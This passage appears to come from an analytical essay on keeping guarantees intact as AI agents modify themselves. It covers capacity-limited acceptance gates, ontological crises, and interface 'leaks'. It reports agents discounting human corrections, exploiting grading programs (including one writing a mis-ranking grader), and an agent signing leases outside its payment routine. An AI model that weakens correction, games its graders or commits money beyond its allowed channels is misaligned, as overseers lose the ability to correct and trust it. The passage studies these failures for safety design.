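The paper proposes a gate that accepts a change on two conditions. The new version must reduce the error on held-out data by more than a margin τ plus what sampling noise could explain. Its rules must also belong to a family whose capacity the designers limited before looking at those data. With high probability, every accepted change then lowers the true error by at least τ. If the error starts at 30%, the best rule in the family has an error of 10% and τ is 2 percentage points, the system can make at most ten changes. The gate can reuse the same held-out data because the statistical bound covers the whole family at once. Wu and colleagues' gate, by contrast, uses up part of its error budget on each test.

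By the lemma, a description that doesn't limit capacity can't support the learning guarantee, so the designers must add a limit. This could exclude many useful successors. As the paper acknowledges, modern neural networks often learn well with far more capacity than worst-case theory would recommend. Capacity may also be hard to calculate, and limits on separate components don't necessarily limit their combined capacity.

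A limit on capacity wouldn't stop the planner from signing leases, either. VC dimension measures the variety of patterns a system can fit, and a planner with a few simple rules could still have a rule to accept every lease. The theorem is about whether a system can learn, which is different from whether it keeps its values.

Changes in how an agent learns matter if people expect to correct it later. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that testing an agent's current behaviour doesn't show how it will learn after it modifies itself. In one of their examples, an agent learns from task rewards and human corrections, but gradually changes its learning rule so that corrections count for less, even as it keeps improving at its task. An interface that shows only the agent's purchases, for example, would hide this change. Wang and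 colleagues propose testing how strongly the agent responds to corrections after it modifies itself. Their evidence is limited to a small synthetic study, so it is unclear how often deployed agents would lose the ability to learn from correction in this way.

### When the terms of V no longer apply

The successor may also stop using the concepts the designers used to state V. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature. The agent understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, and perhaps don't appear at all, its goal is no longer well defined. De Blanc calls an agent's model of its environment its ontology, and this problem an ontological crisis.

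This leak matters when the successor has to apply V using its own model of the world. It does not affect a spending cap enforced by a fixed payment routine, because the routine compares the same numbers however the planner represents money. A goal such as "buy useful supplies" is much more vulnerable.

De Blanc proposes translating states of the new model into states of the old one. If U is the old utility function and φ is the translation, the utility of a new state x is U(φ(x)). If the translation is uncertain, the agent averages U over the possible old states. Data refinement uses a similar but exact link between old and new variables. In an ontological crisis there may be no exact link, so the agent has to look for the best approximation.

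To find a translation between the two models, the method compares their predictions. It translates a new state into the old model, uses the old model to predict what an action will do, and translates the answer back. The result should be close to the new model's own prediction. The method makes the same comparison in the other direction, and also compares what each model predicts the agent will observe. It then searches for the translations that make the total mismatch as small as possible.

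De Blanc tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four squares, then discovers that it has five. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. The best translation from ten runs of the search was approximately:

| Square in the new model | Square in the old model | Utility |
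|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about ½ each | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The agent's goal is still to stand at the right-hand end, which seems correct. The result would be less clear if the original goal had been square 3. New square 4 would have a utility of 1 and new square 3 about ½, but the designers might have meant either "the third square" or "one step from the end". The translation depends only on the structure of the two models, so it can't determine which they meant.

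The method is also limited to small models with a finite number of states and fixed sensors and actions. De Blanc calls it ad hoc and impractical for large models. It can also lose information. Translating either of the two middle squares from the old model to the new one and back recovers the original square only about 85% of the time. After many changes of model, such errors could alter what the agent is trying to do.

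Designers could avoid the problem by fixing the agent's model of the world, but this would make the agent much less powerful. They could also define its goal in terms of its sensor signals, since these keep the same form when the model changes. De Blanc objects that the signals are only a proxy for the changes in the world that people care about, and that the agent may learn to manipulate the signals.

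### Exploitable grading programs

A real system can also depend on an assumption that its protected part doesn't enforce. The kernel in *Infinity Machine* keeps the research agent from changing how it is graded. The paper reports no attempt to escape the sandbox or read hidden test data, although nobody searched the records systematically. But the agents exploited weaknesses in the grading programs four times, usually within a single round of work. In a later run, an agent wrote its own grading program, which ranked solutions in the wrong order. The automatic checks missed this because they tested whether the program accepted valid solutions, but not whether better solutions scored higher.

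Protecting a grader from modification therefore wasn't enough. A higher score also had to mean a better solution, which depended on how carefully someone had written the grader and how good the agents were at finding its flaws.

### What a leak refutes

The best reply to these examples is that the theorem is still true, and a leak only shows that a system doesn't conform to the interface. The theorem about the payment routine is about ordinary whole numbers. The 8-bit machine doesn't add the way ordinary whole numbers do, so it never conformed to the interface and the theorem never applied to it.

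A leak also shows the designers what to add, and the repair can be simple. They could have the routine test c ≤ 100 − s before it adds anything. Since s is between 0 and 100, so is 100 − s, and the routine calculates s + c only if the test passes, which means the sum is at most 100. The interface then needs to require only that the machine can store c and the numbers from 0 to 100 correctly. The 8-bit machine meets this condition for any c up to 127, so the repaired guarantee covers it too.

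The lease needs a stricter reading of the interface. If the interface only requires s to record what the payment routine has paid, the new agent conforms to it, and the designers chose the wrong V. But if they also specify that the routine is the agent's only way to commit the company's money, any agent with an unrestricted email account fails to conform, whichever planner it uses. They can then remove the account or make the routine approve every contract. The reply is less helpful for an ontological crisis. The designers learn that they need a translation between models, but nobody has a reliable way to find one for a large system.

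The designers also must notice a leak before they can repair it, and a more capable successor may notice it first. This is a good reason to write down conditions that seem too obvious to mention. If the designers write down "The payment routine is the agent's only way to commit the company's money", an engineer can check it against a list of the agent's accounts and tools before installing a better planner.
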